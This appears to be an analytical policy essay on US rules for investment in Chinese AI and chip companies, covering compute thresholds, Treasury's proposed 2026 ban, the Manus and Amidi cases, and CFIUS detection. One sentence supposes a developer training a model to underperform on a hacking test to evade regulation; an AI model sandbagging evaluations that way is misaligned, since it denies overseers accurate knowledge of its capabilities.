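The same change of President brought no comparable reversal of the outbound rule. The Trump administration reviewed the rule, kept it and did not propose replacing it until October 2026. A written rule may be harder to reverse because a change affects every investor and, in this case, has to go through public comment. But both Presidents wanted to restrict American investment in Chinese technology, so the rule has not yet been tested under a President who disagrees with its purpose.

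### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is the number of deals that companies abandon because they can't predict what the government will do. CFIUS reports part of it. In 2025, the parties to seven notices abandoned their deals over the committee's security concerns, up from four in 2024. That count includes only parties that had filed, so it leaves out foreign buyers who never made an offer because they expected a long review.

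We can learn even less from Treasury's hundred or so notifications under the outbound rule, because they don't include deals that investors dropped. Researchers could confidentially survey venture funds on how many Chinese deals they dropped and why. If a fund dropped a deal because the rule clearly banned it, that would be evidence that the rule was predictable, but not if the fund's lawyers couldn't interpret "intended" or find out how much compute a company had used, which would be evidence that it wasn't.

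CFIUS could also publish, without naming the companies, how many calendar days each deal took from the first draft filing to the final answer, including refilings and funding lapses. Treasury could report how many outbound deals it had questioned after closing, how long each inquiry took and how many ended with a penalty.

An experiment could test how well people understand the criteria. Researchers could give ten lawyers the same file on a Chinese AI company and count how often they classified the investment the same way under the outbound rule. CFIUS could give ten other lawyers files from closed cases, with the names removed, and ask them to predict whether it had cleared the deal, imposed conditions or refused. The files would need to include many difficult cases, because otherwise a lawyer who always predicted clearance would be right about nine times in ten.

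## Whether a written definition of dangerous AI can keep up

The outbound rule's main AI tests are fixed thresholds of training compute, but Treasury is worried about what a model can do, such as find weaknesses in a computer network or choose targets for a missile. The rule uses compute as a proxy for ability because compute is easier to measure. The proxy works only while a given amount of compute produces roughly the same ability, and that amount has produced more ability each year.

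A compute threshold that nobody updates tends to miss more dangerous models as better methods let developers build them with less compute, and to catch more harmless commercial models as chips get cheaper. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by June 2025.

Treasury's computing thresholds were partly a matter of judgment from the start. In its 2024 proposal, Treasury was still considering 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations for one of them, according to a post on LexBlog, and the highest of those is a hundred times the lowest.

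### How ability came apart from compute

Two of the imaginary start-ups in the earlier worked example have models with the same dimensions as real ones. The model with 37 billion active parameters matches DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released a week before the outbound rule took effect. The model with 405 billion parameters matches Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was released five months before DeepSeek-V3.

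DeepSeek's model used less than a tenth as much compute as Meta's but scored higher in DeepSeek's own tests. It scored 90 per cent on 500 mathematics problems, against 74 per cent for Meta's model, and 59 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against 51 per cent. The compute thresholds alone would let an American fund invest in a Chinese developer of a model like DeepSeek's, provided it reported the deal, but not in a Chinese developer of a model like Meta's.

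This was part of a long trend. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continues, the compute needed to match a 10²⁵ model from January 2025 falls after *t* months to:

10²⁵ × 2^(−*t*/8)

After two years, the requirement falls to 1.25 × 10²⁴, an eighth of the original figure. This estimate is uncertain. The researchers' range for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, so two years of progress could divide the requirement by anything from 3 to 28.

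The rate may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the past gain to changes that help large models much more than small ones, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If this is right, a threshold of 10²³ goes out of date more slowly than one of 10²⁵, and the two would need different rates of adjustment.

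Developers can also improve a model after the part of training that uses the most computing power. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and further training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. DeepSeek did this to the base version of V3 to make R1, which it released in January 2025. V3 solved 39 per cent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and R1 solved 80 per cent. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that the extra training took about 147,000 hours of chip time, roughly 5 per cent of the chip time it had used to train V3. An addition that small would seldom push a model over a legal threshold.

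Distillation makes compute harder to count because another company used some of it. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) started with an open Chinese model of 32 billion parameters and collected 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini. They trained the model on these questions for 26 minutes, using 16 chips, and its score on the same competition rose from 27 to 50 per cent.

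Under Treasury's guidance, investors should add up the compute behind every model involved. This is sensible in principle, but an investor in a company that used Gemini this way would first have to learn that it had, which the company might not want to admit. The investor would then need to know the compute behind Gemini, which Google doesn't publish. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

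Muennighoff and colleagues then had their model work on each problem for longer. Whenever it was about to stop, their software added the word "Wait", and the model went on checking its answer. The score rose again, from 50 to 57 per cent, with no further training. Many developers now sell models that spend more computation on harder questions, and users can run many copies on parts of one task. None of this extra computation counts towards the training total. If two laboratories had identical models, the one with more chips would get better results.

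Compute is still useful to an investor because, among models made at about the same time by similar methods, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. Very large training runs are also expensive, and an investor might supply the money, so an investment rule has a better reason than most to count compute. But a lawyer in 2027 would be relying on a relationship between compute and capability that officials observed in 2024.

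Treasury's end-use tests cover some dangerous models below the compute thresholds. But the tests apply only on the day of the deal, and a company can later license a general office model to an army.

### Why Treasury couldn't just change the number

The current rule requires Treasury to reassess its thresholds periodically, so Treasury could have kept the tests and changed the thresholds. But the original rule took nearly 17 months to go from first outline to taking effect. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of more than four in that time. A threshold that was right when officials proposed it would be well out of date by the time it took effect.

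A rule could instead lower its own threshold on a schedule. If a threshold of 10²⁵ halved every eight months, it would fall to about 5.5 × 10²² after five years. That is lower than the figure for the small consumer chatbot in the worked example, which an American fund can back today without telling anyone. At best, the schedule would keep the threshold at one level of ability. By 2030 officials might well think that level too ordinary to restrict, and they would have to reopen the rule anyway.

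Regulators could also test ability directly, for example by banning investment in companies whose models reach a certain score on a hacking test. The investor would then need access to the model and the skill to test it. The developer could train the model to do badly on the test, or improve the model a month after the deal closed. Rhodium Group gives a related explanation for Treasury's new proposal, which is that AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models.

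### The proposed ban on investing in AI developers

Treasury released its proposal on 22 October 2026, and the Federal Register published it four days later. The proposal would drop both the compute tests and the end-use tests. According to WilmerHale, it would instead bar Americans from making a covered investment in a covered foreign person that develops any "super intelligence system", or SI system.

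Stan (2026) reports in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that the proposal's term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order of 29 September in which President Trump renamed AI. The term covers quite ordinary software in the proposal, although "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human.

According to Rhodium Group, the definition includes anything that runs on a model, including agent software (programs that carry out tasks for a user), humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. The consumer chatbot with 7 billion parameters would move from the free class to the prohibited one, as would a deal with a company that makes software for self-driving tractors, if its model is small and it has no military customers. Investors in a Chinese maker of AI for surgical robots, who can now invest if they report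 the deal, would be barred from investing.

Wiley Rein's briefing, *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, calls the changes to the covered technologies and countries "modest" but ranks the AI restrictions among the most significant. WilmerHale calls the treatment of AI "significantly more restrictive" than the current regime. Both descriptions are fair, because investors would still classify their own deals, as they do now, but could make far fewer AI deals.

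Treasury's public statements give only a general reason. Secretary Scott Bessent said the regulations would "prevent our adversaries from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies", a goal that would justify a narrow ban as well as a broad one. Congress had given Treasury the power to write a narrow ban. *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) notes that the COINS Act authorises the Secretary to set technical parameters in five sectors, including AI.

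Treasury still uses technical thresholds for some technologies. Its proposal would ban investment in companies working on high-bandwidth memory, for example, but only require notification for many less advanced chips. A chip's physical properties don't change after it leaves the factory, so a written description of it stays accurate for longer. For brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain to a machine, Treasury proposes the same rule as for AI, a ban with no technical threshold and no option to report instead, according to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment* (2026).

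Accounts differ on whether the proposal would exempt small investments. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that it would apply only to investments of more than $50,000. Inside BCI finds no such exemption for direct investments in brain-computer interface companies. A $50,000 threshold would help an individual backing a friend's start-up but hardly any venture funds.

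The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the early responses mostly concerned biotechnology. Targeted News Service lists a 26 October letter in which Locust Walk and Banyan Bio asked Treasury to exempt American-controlled companies that license drugs, and a 21 November letter from the Neuropathy Action Foundation, which was worried about treatments for rare diseases.

The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), a coalition that campaigns for intellectual property rights, supported Treasury's aims but said it would also file comments. It wants Treasury to separate risky deals from those that bring foreign discoveries "into American hands" (C4IP, 2026). An American carmaker could make the same complaint about AI if it wanted to learn from a Chinese developer of driving software through a joint venture.

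### A broad ban instead of a review

Treasury responded to a definition that covered too few deals by adopting one that covers too many. It chose to ban every deal that meets the broad definition, though it could have used the same definition to select deals for official review, as Britain does.

The ban would make some of the lawyer's work easier. Nobody would have to estimate a start-up's training compute, ask which models it had distilled or guess what its engineers intended. A developer couldn't escape the ban by ending a training run just short of a threshold or by hiding a military customer. It could still try to avoid counting as Chinese, but the proposal also widens the tests for whether a company is Chinese.

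The ban also suits the view that American backing is dangerous whatever the company currently makes. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". Someone who believes this about general-purpose AI has little reason to care whether a company is now making chatbots or drones.

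But a simple definition doesn't settle every case. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told the same reporters that investors would need "more substantial compliance programs". Without size and use in the definition, the difficult cases will be about what counts as developing an SI system. A Chinese company that trains its own driving model clearly develops one. A carmaker that installs a supplier's model might also count, since Rhodium Group reads the definition as including the vehicle itself. So might a restaurant chain that adapts an open model to take orders.

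The current rule exempts companies that adapt another firm's model only for internal use, with exceptions for some kinds of internal use. The U.S. Department of the Treasury says it has carried over some of the current definitions where they are consistent with the COINS Act. If the final regulations drop this exemption, an insurer that tunes a model to sort its own paperwork could become off limits to American investors. As more products come to run on models, a ban on funding anyone who develops one will also cover more of the Chinese economy each year without any change to its wording, and would catch more harmless companies. A compute threshold has the opposite problem, since it tends to miss more of the dangerous models over time.

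How much that matters depends on what the harmless deals are worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that Americans want to make 100 investments in Chinese AI companies. Five would each do $100 million of damage to American security, and the other 95 would each benefit Americans by $2 million. A review costs $400,000 per deal. The losses under each policy, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Policy | Damage from deals it misses | Benefit lost from harmless deals | Cost of reviews | Total |
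|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Compute line that stops 2 harmful deals and 10 harmless ones | 300 | 20 | 0 | 320 |
| Ban on all 100 deals | 0 | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Review that stops 4 harmful deals and 10 harmless ones | 100 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| Review that stops 3 harmful deals and 10 harmless ones | 200 | 20 | 40 | 260 |

On these figures, review is better than a ban if officials find four of the five dangerous deals, and worse if they find only three. Officials who doubt they can tell dangerous Chinese AI companies from harmless ones therefore have a reasonable case for banning investment in all of them. But if each harmful deal did only $30 million of damage, the ban would cost more than having no restriction.

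The table also assumes that a Chinese company that loses its American investor gets no equivalent help elsewhere. The American ban doesn't bind investors from Europe or the Gulf. If they supplied the same money and expertise, the damage would happen anyway and Americans would lose the harmless deals. With the figures above, the ban would do more harm than good if foreign investors replaced more than 62 per cent of the dangerous help.

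Rhodium Group reports that Treasury worries American drug companies could lose access to Chinese biotechnology discoveries that European rivals could still buy. Rhodium expects the administration to use trade agreements to press other countries into similar controls. How far this worry applies to AI depends on whether American venture firms offer something that others can't. A ban on nearly every private AI deal stops plain capital as well as the "smart money" that Kilcrease wanted to target.

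Making AI deals illegal would also end the routine notifications that Treasury has been receiving from individual investors, entrepreneurs, venture firms and banks. Without them, officials would find it harder to tell whether a narrower ban would be enough.

### Whether a committee would keep up better

Officials who reviewed each deal could ask how many chips the company has, what its latest model can do and who has been hiring its engineers, instead of relying on a number from 2024. If a cheap new training method appeared, they could take it into account within a month.

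Review committees can only examine the deals that reach them, and a written definition usually decides which ones do. CFIUS's filing requirements depend partly on export control lists, which are also hard to keep current with AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration added to those controls the weights, or learned parameters, of certain unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the measure. If it had survived, whether a foreign investor in an American AI developer had to file with CFIUS could have depended on how much computation was used to train the developer's models. Rhodium Group is watching whether the Commerce Department, which runs the controls, now follows Treasury in abandoning compute thresholds.

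As in Britain, a broad definition does less harm when it triggers a review than when it bans a deal, and the caseload might be manageable. Treasury receives about 57 outbound notifications a year, including those for chips, which is a sixth of the filings CFIUS received in 2025. A review would also have to cover AI deals that are now unrestricted or banned, so the caseload would be higher than that.

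Officials who review deals case by case still need some idea of what makes an AI company dangerous. If they write it down, it will go out of date like any other definition, although they can revise internal guidance much faster than a regulation. Without written guidance, they may treat similar deals differently. Suppose they cleared one fund's stake in a Chinese model developer in March and refused another fund's stake in a similar company in September. The reason might be that the second developer's model had become more capable, that new intelligence had arrived, or that the President was preparing for trade talks with Beijing. If the review were as confidential as CFIUS's, a fund couldn't tell which.

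Treasury may face some of this problem even under a ban. If the final regulations keep something like the current national interest exemption, officials could use it to let harmless AI deals through. Treasury expects to grant the current exemption rarely, and if it treats the new one the same way, the ban will stay as broad as written. If officials grant it often, they will be reviewing deals case by case with a presumption of refusal, much as Kilcrease suggested for advanced chips, and will need criteria for telling a harmless AI company from a dangerous one.

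## Evasion and detection: how each system is avoided and how breaches come to light

Investors can avoid both systems, and some ways of doing so are legal. Suppose an American fund wants to invest in a Chinese robotics company. If the fund waits until the company lists on a stock exchange and buys ordinary shares there, this is lawful structuring, because the outbound rule exempts the purchase. If the fund buys earlier because its lawyer never asked what the company's software does, it has misjudged the deal, either through carelessness or because it preferred not to know. If it knows the rule bans the deal and buys through a friend's company in Dubai, it is concealing a breach.

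The government can stop investors from lawfully structuring deals to avoid the rules only by changing the law. Clearer guidance prevents some honest mistakes and penalties discourage deliberate violations, but the government needs investigators to find hidden deals.

### What each design invites

The outbound rule uses fixed criteria, so anyone can work out how to avoid meeting them. For example, if Chinese citizens own 55 per cent of a start-up registered and run abroad, they can sell a 6 per cent stake to a European fund and give up their majority of votes and board seats. The company then no longer meets the ownership test, even if the same founders still manage it. The rule forbids transactions meant to evade it, but officials would need evidence of the motive, because companies also have ordinary reasons to take on foreign shareholders or move abroad.

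Under self-assessment, eagerness to close a deal can also lead investors to misjudge whether the ban covers it, and if they decide it does not, nobody checks their reasoning at the time.

Parties can structure deals to avoid CFIUS review too, as G42 and Cerebras tried to do by switching to non-voting shares. The 2018 law gives the committee power over arrangements designed to evade its review, which makes this riskier. Not filing is simpler and usually lawful, though officials may open a case later.

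Failing to make a mandatory filing is a breach. CFIUS formally found two such breaches in 2025, and parties self-reported other possible failures to file, some of which CFIUS is still investigating. The law firm A&O Shearman, in its briefing *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, counts one formal finding in 2024 and notes that the committee doesn't appear to have fined anyone for a missed filing in 2025.

Companies that file with CFIUS have a reason to hide bad news, so CFIUS treats a material misstatement, omission or false certification as a violation in itself. In 2024 it disclosed a $1.25 million penalty over a filing with five material misstatements, including forged documents and signatures. An investor who wrongly treats an outbound deal as unrestricted files nothing, which removes one temptation to lie but also leaves officials with no document to check for false statements.

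### Benchmark's investment in Manus

In 2025 Benchmark Capital, a Californian venture firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus. In March the start-up had launched an AI agent that could browse the internet, write reports and build mobile apps. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan.

Benchmark didn't notify Treasury of its investment in the Chinese startup Manus AI. Other American investors criticised the deal in public, and one of them, Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund, wrote that Benchmark's partners were "def assets to China". According to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025), Treasury contacted the firm after this criticism to ask whether the outbound rule covered the investment and, if not, why not.

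Several law firms had already advised Benchmark that the rule didn't apply. They argued that Manus was a "wrapper", a company that builds products on other companies' models, and so wasn't developing its own AI models. Manus used models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba, among others.

The difficulty with this argument is that Manus fine-tuned some of those models, meaning that it trained them further for its own purposes. The outbound rule counts substantive changes to another company's model as development. If Manus's changes were substantive, and if Treasury also counted the original training, the deal could easily have been notifiable. One of Alibaba's smaller models of the time had about 7 billion parameters and up to 18 trillion training tokens:

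6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²³

That is more than seven times the lowest compute threshold. Semafor doesn't report which models Manus changed or by how much, so outsiders can't resolve the question.

Benchmark's lawyers also argued that Manus didn't advance AI in China because it didn't train the models it relied on. Semafor's reporter doubted this, since much of the recent progress in AI had come from running existing models in better ways, and Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had written that its agent showed "emergent capabilities". Both sides were discussing the rule's purpose, but the test in its text is whether a company develops a listed system, which a company can do without advancing the field.

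The lawyers' other main argument was that Manus wasn't Chinese. Butterfly Effect was a Cayman Islands company with staff in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it kept its data on Western companies' servers outside China. The rule doesn't consider where a company's servers are. The Cayman registration didn't settle the matter because the rule also considers headquarters, main place of business and ownership. Lawyers could argue in good faith about the main place of business of a company with staff in four countries. The ownership test should have been easier to apply, but only for someone who had seen the list of shareholders.

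### What happened to Manus afterwards

Manus moved its team to Singapore in mid-2025, closed most of its Chinese operations and laid off staff in China. Rhodium Group suggests that the move made it hard for Treasury to justify its review. But the Semafor report that Rhodium links to came out in May, before the move, and describes no outcome. The current rule also applies to a company as it was on the day of the deal, so a later move could help people who invested afterwards but shouldn't have changed the result for Benchmark.

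Treasury hasn't announced a result. It can't have fined Benchmark before July 2026, because it issued the programme's first penalty that month, to another company.

Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion in December 2025, but the sale did not end the argument over whether Manus was Chinese. China's commerce ministry began examining the sale in January. From March, the authorities barred two co-founders, Ji and Xiao Hong, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the country's top economic planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

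In June, Manus's early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, were planning to buy the company back from Meta for $2 billion, as The Business Times reported in *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By August it was returning to independence. It told some users it would delete data they had created since the Meta purchase, according to ChinaTechNews's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

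By October, Manus had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, and it planned to hire in China and abroad. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) lists Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund among the other investors, but not Benchmark.

These events suggest that the rule's tests, which cover offices, registration and shares, can fail to detect what worries Treasury, though the events don't prove that Benchmark's lawyers misread the rule. The Chinese government could still hold the founders in China and undo the company's sale after the company had moved to Singapore and let most of its Chinese staff go.

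### New tests for control and place of business

Under the proposed 2026 rule, a company could count as Chinese even if Chinese persons owned less than half of it and its formal headquarters were outside China. According to Rhodium Group, the rule would extend coverage to any company that a Chinese person can control or direct, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". It would also expand the definition of a company's principal place of business to include the place where it carries out its main activities.

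Treasury's 2024 proposal already contained a version of the control test, covering companies that the Chinese government had the power to direct, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. The new test would extend this to control by private Chinese citizens, companies and permanent residents.

Suppose two Chinese founders move their start-up from Shanghai to Singapore. They own 30 per cent of the shares, but a contract with the other shareholders lets them choose the management. Under the current tests, an American fund could conclude that the start-up isn't Chinese, provided its main business and headquarters have really moved and no other Chinese shareholders bring Chinese ownership to half. Under the proposal, the contract alone could make it a covered foreign person. If the founders had moved only the registered office and left the engineers in Shanghai, the place-of-business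 test could cover it too.

Rhodium Group thinks Treasury probably widened the tests to prevent another deal like Benchmark's investment in Manus. The "wrapper" argument would also be much weaker, because the proposed definition of an SI system includes agent software that runs on a model. An investor in a similar company would find it much harder to claim that the company's business or address put the deal outside the rule.

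However, investors will find the new test harder to apply. An investor can add up shares, but the words "or otherwise" could include a family connection or an informal promise. The law firm Troutman notes that the COINS Act's wording on companies less than half Chinese-owned presents "less of a clear line" and may make those companies harder to check. A Chinese citizen who manages a start-up in London could raise the same question, even if the business has no other connection to China. Treasury would make evasion harder, but investors would lose some of the certainty they wanted from a written rule.

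### The first outbound penalty

Amidi, LLC is the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Californian organisation that invests in start-ups and introduces them to large companies. On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested about $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, a private company known as Noematrix. The company develops AI that lets robots interpret their surroundings and carry out physical tasks in places such as warehouses and homes.

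The outbound rule lets an American company's foreign subsidiary make such a deal, but the American parent has to report it within 30 days. Amidi didn't, so Treasury fined it $200,000 in July 2026 and announced the penalty on 7 October, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*.

Treasury found the deal through its "regular and ongoing compliance and market monitoring efforts", as *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports. Officials may have searched Chinese company records or a commercial database of funding rounds, but Treasury gave no further detail. The announcement also doesn't settle whether Amidi overlooked, misread or chose to ignore the duty. Managers of a small fund in China could easily make an investment of this size without considering the paperwork required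 of their American parent.

The $200,000 penalty was for failing to report. Treasury didn't accuse Noematrix of wrongdoing or find the investment itself illegal. It also didn't explain how it calculated the amount, as 方 notes in *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

The fine was more than twice the investment:

$200,000 ÷ $92,478 ≈ 2.2

The penalty could be that high because the maximum is either twice the deal's value or a fixed sum, whichever is larger. Twice the deal's value was $184,956. The fixed sum was $377,700 for 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). Amidi paid about 53 per cent of the 2025 maximum, or slightly less of the July 2026 maximum if Treasury had raised the fixed sum again by then. In its *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance*, US Treasury stresses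 prompt and complete self-disclosure, but it found Amidi's case through its own monitoring.

Whether a fine like this deters other investors depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. Suppose that preparing a notification costs $20,000, an invented figure. An investor who cares only about money will report if the expected fine is larger than that cost. With a fine of $200,000, the break-even chance of being caught is:

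$20,000 ÷ $200,000 = 10 per cent

Most investors also care about their reputation and about obeying the law, so many would report at much lower odds.

Amidi could have kept the investment by filing a form. The AI ban that WilmerHale describes would appear to prohibit the same deal, since the proposed definition of an SI system includes industrial robots. A $50,000 small-deal exemption, if the proposal contains one, wouldn't help. If the ban applied, Amidi would have to take all reasonable steps to stop its Chinese fund from investing.

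A ban also changes what an investor can gain by hiding an investment. If the fund had expected to double its money, obeying a ban would have cost it $92,478 in profit, rather than just the cost of filing a form. With the same fine, the break-even chance of detection rises from 10 per cent to about 46 per cent. The power to force a sale would lower that figure, because the fund could lose its profit as well as pay the fine. Even so, Treasury would need to catch more violators, or fine them more, to deter the same kind of investor.

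### Deals that CFIUS has to find for itself

CFIUS calls a deal within its power that the parties didn't file a non-notified transaction. Its officials look for these deals in press reports, commercial databases, classified reports, tips from the public and referrals from other agencies. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible ones and examined a small share more closely. A&O Shearman gives the figures for the year before:

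| Non-notified transactions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Examined to decide whether to open an inquiry | 98 | 90 |
| Official inquiries opened | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested | 12 | 9 |

In two more cases in 2025, the parties filed after officials contacted them but before receiving a formal request. Even counting those two, the effort produced only 11 filings for its 62 inquiries, or about one for every six.

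That ratio is hard to interpret. Officials may have asked about many deals that turned out to be harmless or outside the committee's power. They may also have had too few staff to pursue some of the doubtful ones. None of these figures measures violations, because the parties to most unfiled deals had no duty to file.

The larger uncertainty is about the deals that officials set aside. "Thousands" implies at least 2,000, so the 90 they examined were at most 4.5 per cent of the total. A quick look is probably enough to rule out a foreign purchase of a shoe shop, but an obscure supplier of specialised chips might look just as unimportant in a database.

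Companies' lawyers know that few of the committee's inquiries lead to a request for a filing. A&O Shearman suggests that it may sometimes make sense for parties to wait for that request instead of filing as soon as officials contact them. Waiting is lawful where filing is voluntary, and it saves work if the committee loses interest, but it also leaves a risky deal unreviewed for longer.

### Jupiter Systems and HieFo

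Suirui, a Chinese-owned company, bought the American business Jupiter Systems in 2020. Jupiter makes display equipment that customers use in sensitive places such as control rooms, and CFIUS was concerned that someone could compromise its products in military and critical infrastructure sites. On 8 July 2025 President Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter.

The government could force the sale of Jupiter five years after its purchase only because CFIUS can review completed deals with no time limit. But equipment that Jupiter sold in those five years could stay in use after the sale.

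CFIUS found another case faster. In April 2024 HieFo, a company registered in Delaware, bought chip-making assets from EMCORE for $2.9 million. The parties didn't file with the committee, but its non-notified team found the purchase. On 2 January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the assets within 180 days because a Chinese citizen controlled the company.

HieFo's Delaware registration didn't protect it, because CFIUS looks at who controls a buyer. The order to sell also restricted access to private technical information and required weekly certifications until the sale. According to Troutman, the case shows that the government can undo even a small completed deal. But the order came about 20 months after the purchase.

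### What officials see

When parties file with CFIUS before closing, officials can study the deal while they can still stop it. If the parties don't file, officials start with whatever information they can find, as in the HieFo case.

Treasury normally learns of an outbound deal only after it closes, and only if the investor judges it notifiable. If a fund wrongly concludes that a banned deal is allowed and needs no notice, Treasury's records look the same as if the fund had been right.

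The U.S. Department of the Treasury monitors deals that investors may have failed to report or that may be prohibited. Publicity helps it spot the large ones, since venture firms like to announce their successes, and rivals complained loudly about Benchmark. Treasury also runs a tips line. Amidi's case shows that monitoring can pick up a small investment too, though one case doesn't show how many similar ones it missed.

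If officials suspect a breach, CFIUS can inspect the American company, but Treasury can't send inspectors into a laboratory in Shanghai. The proposed AI ban would make this matter less, since Treasury would no longer have to establish the Chinese company's compute or intentions. But determined investors would have more reason to keep their names off the shareholder list, for example by having a nominee hold the shares for them.

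For technologies that stay notifiable, Treasury may also get reports from American executives at foreign companies. The proposal would require these executives to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. At present they only have to keep out of prohibited deals. A foreign fund that never planned to contact Treasury might then have an American partner who was personally liable for failing to report.

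### How to estimate the breaches nobody has found

Nobody knows how many breaches go undetected under either system. The one outbound penalty and CFIUS's two findings on mandatory filings are too few to compare. Such counts also depend on how hard officials look, so a rise could mean more breaches or better detection.

Random audits would give a better estimate of how often investors break the rules. The Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax Americans fail to report. Treasury could similarly list every known investment in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies that might involve an American, pick 200 at random and investigate each one fully. It would need to see the investors' files, including their lawyers' questions to the Chinese companies and the companies' answers.

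If *k* of *n* audited deals are undetected breaches, the estimated rate is *p* = *k*/*n*, with a margin of error of roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 20 of the 200 turned out to be breaches, the estimated breach rate would be 10 per cent, give or take about 4 percentage points. Treasury should count misjudged deals separately from concealed ones, because better guidance might prevent most misjudgements without reducing concealment.

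CFIUS could start by drawing 200 deals at random from the thousands of possible non-notified transactions it sets aside each year and examining them as carefully as it did the 90. This would show how often it wrongly sets aside a deal that matters. If it had set aside 3,000, even four such deals in the sample would suggest about 60 in all, several times the number of filings it requested in 2025. It would have to report missed mandatory filings separately, since only those would be breaches.

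A sample can't include deals that never reached the list. To estimate those, officials could compare two separate sources, as ecologists do when they count fish by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose that commercial databases lead Treasury to 40 unreported deals, tips lead it to 30, and 12 deals appear in both. The estimated total is:

(40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

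Treasury would know of 58 different deals and could infer that about 42 more exist. The method assumes that a deal found in one source is no more likely to appear in the other. In practice, a well-publicised deal is likely to appear in both sources, while a stake held secretly through a nominee is likely to appear in neither, so the true total would probably be higher.

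## Who does the work, what it costs and what they must know

The government would have to pay investigators to carry out random audits. Self-assessment looks cheap partly because law firms and venture funds do most of the work, and their spending doesn't appear in any public budget. A fair comparison has to include everyone's spending and the harm from wrong decisions.

### Kaplow's break-even point

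Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that a rule typically costs more to create than a standard, because whoever writes it has to work out the details in advance. He said a standard costs more each time someone uses it, because people who want to obey it have to predict what it requires, and whoever judges them later has to decide that too. So a government should be more willing to write a rule when many people will face the same question.

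Suppose that a detailed rule costs *D* more to write than a general instruction to a committee. Classifying one deal under the rule costs *c*, and reviewing one costs *r*. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of similar deals, *n*, is large enough:

*n* > *D* ÷ (*r* − *c*)

The earlier comparison of mixed systems used invented costs of $20,000 to classify a deal and $400,000 to review one. At those costs, each deal classified under the rule instead of reviewed saves $380,000. If the rule costs $9.5 million more to write, the savings cover the difference after 25 deals.

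That leaves out mistakes. If mistakes cost an average of *x* per deal under the rule and *y* per deal under review, the condition becomes:

*n* > *D* ÷ ((*r* + *y*) − (*c* + *x*))

Suppose that a wrong decision costs $4 million on average, whether it lets a dangerous deal through or stops a harmless one, and that reviewers get 5 per cent of deals wrong. Mistakes then add $200,000 to the cost of each review. The number of deals needed depends heavily on how often the rule is wrong:

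| Share of deals the rule gets wrong | Cost of mistakes per deal | Saving per deal compared with review | Deals needed to repay the drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200,000 | $380,000 | 25 |
| 10% | $400,000 | $180,000 | 53 |
| 12% | $480,000 | $100,000 | 95 |
| 14% | $560,000 | $20,000 | 475 |
| 14.5% | $580,000 | $0 | Never |

When a definition goes out of date, as compute thresholds do, its error rate rises and it moves down this table. Redrafting it may lower the error rate again, but the savings must then cover the new drafting cost too. Treasury proposed replacing the outbound rule after about 21 months. By then investors had reported roughly 100 deals and classified an unknown number more, since they also had to check deals that turned out to be banned or to need no report.

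Kaplow was writing about standards that get their content only after people have acted, whereas CFIUS usually decides before a deal closes. A buyer who files has to wait, but it doesn't have to risk money on a prediction of what CFIUS will decide.

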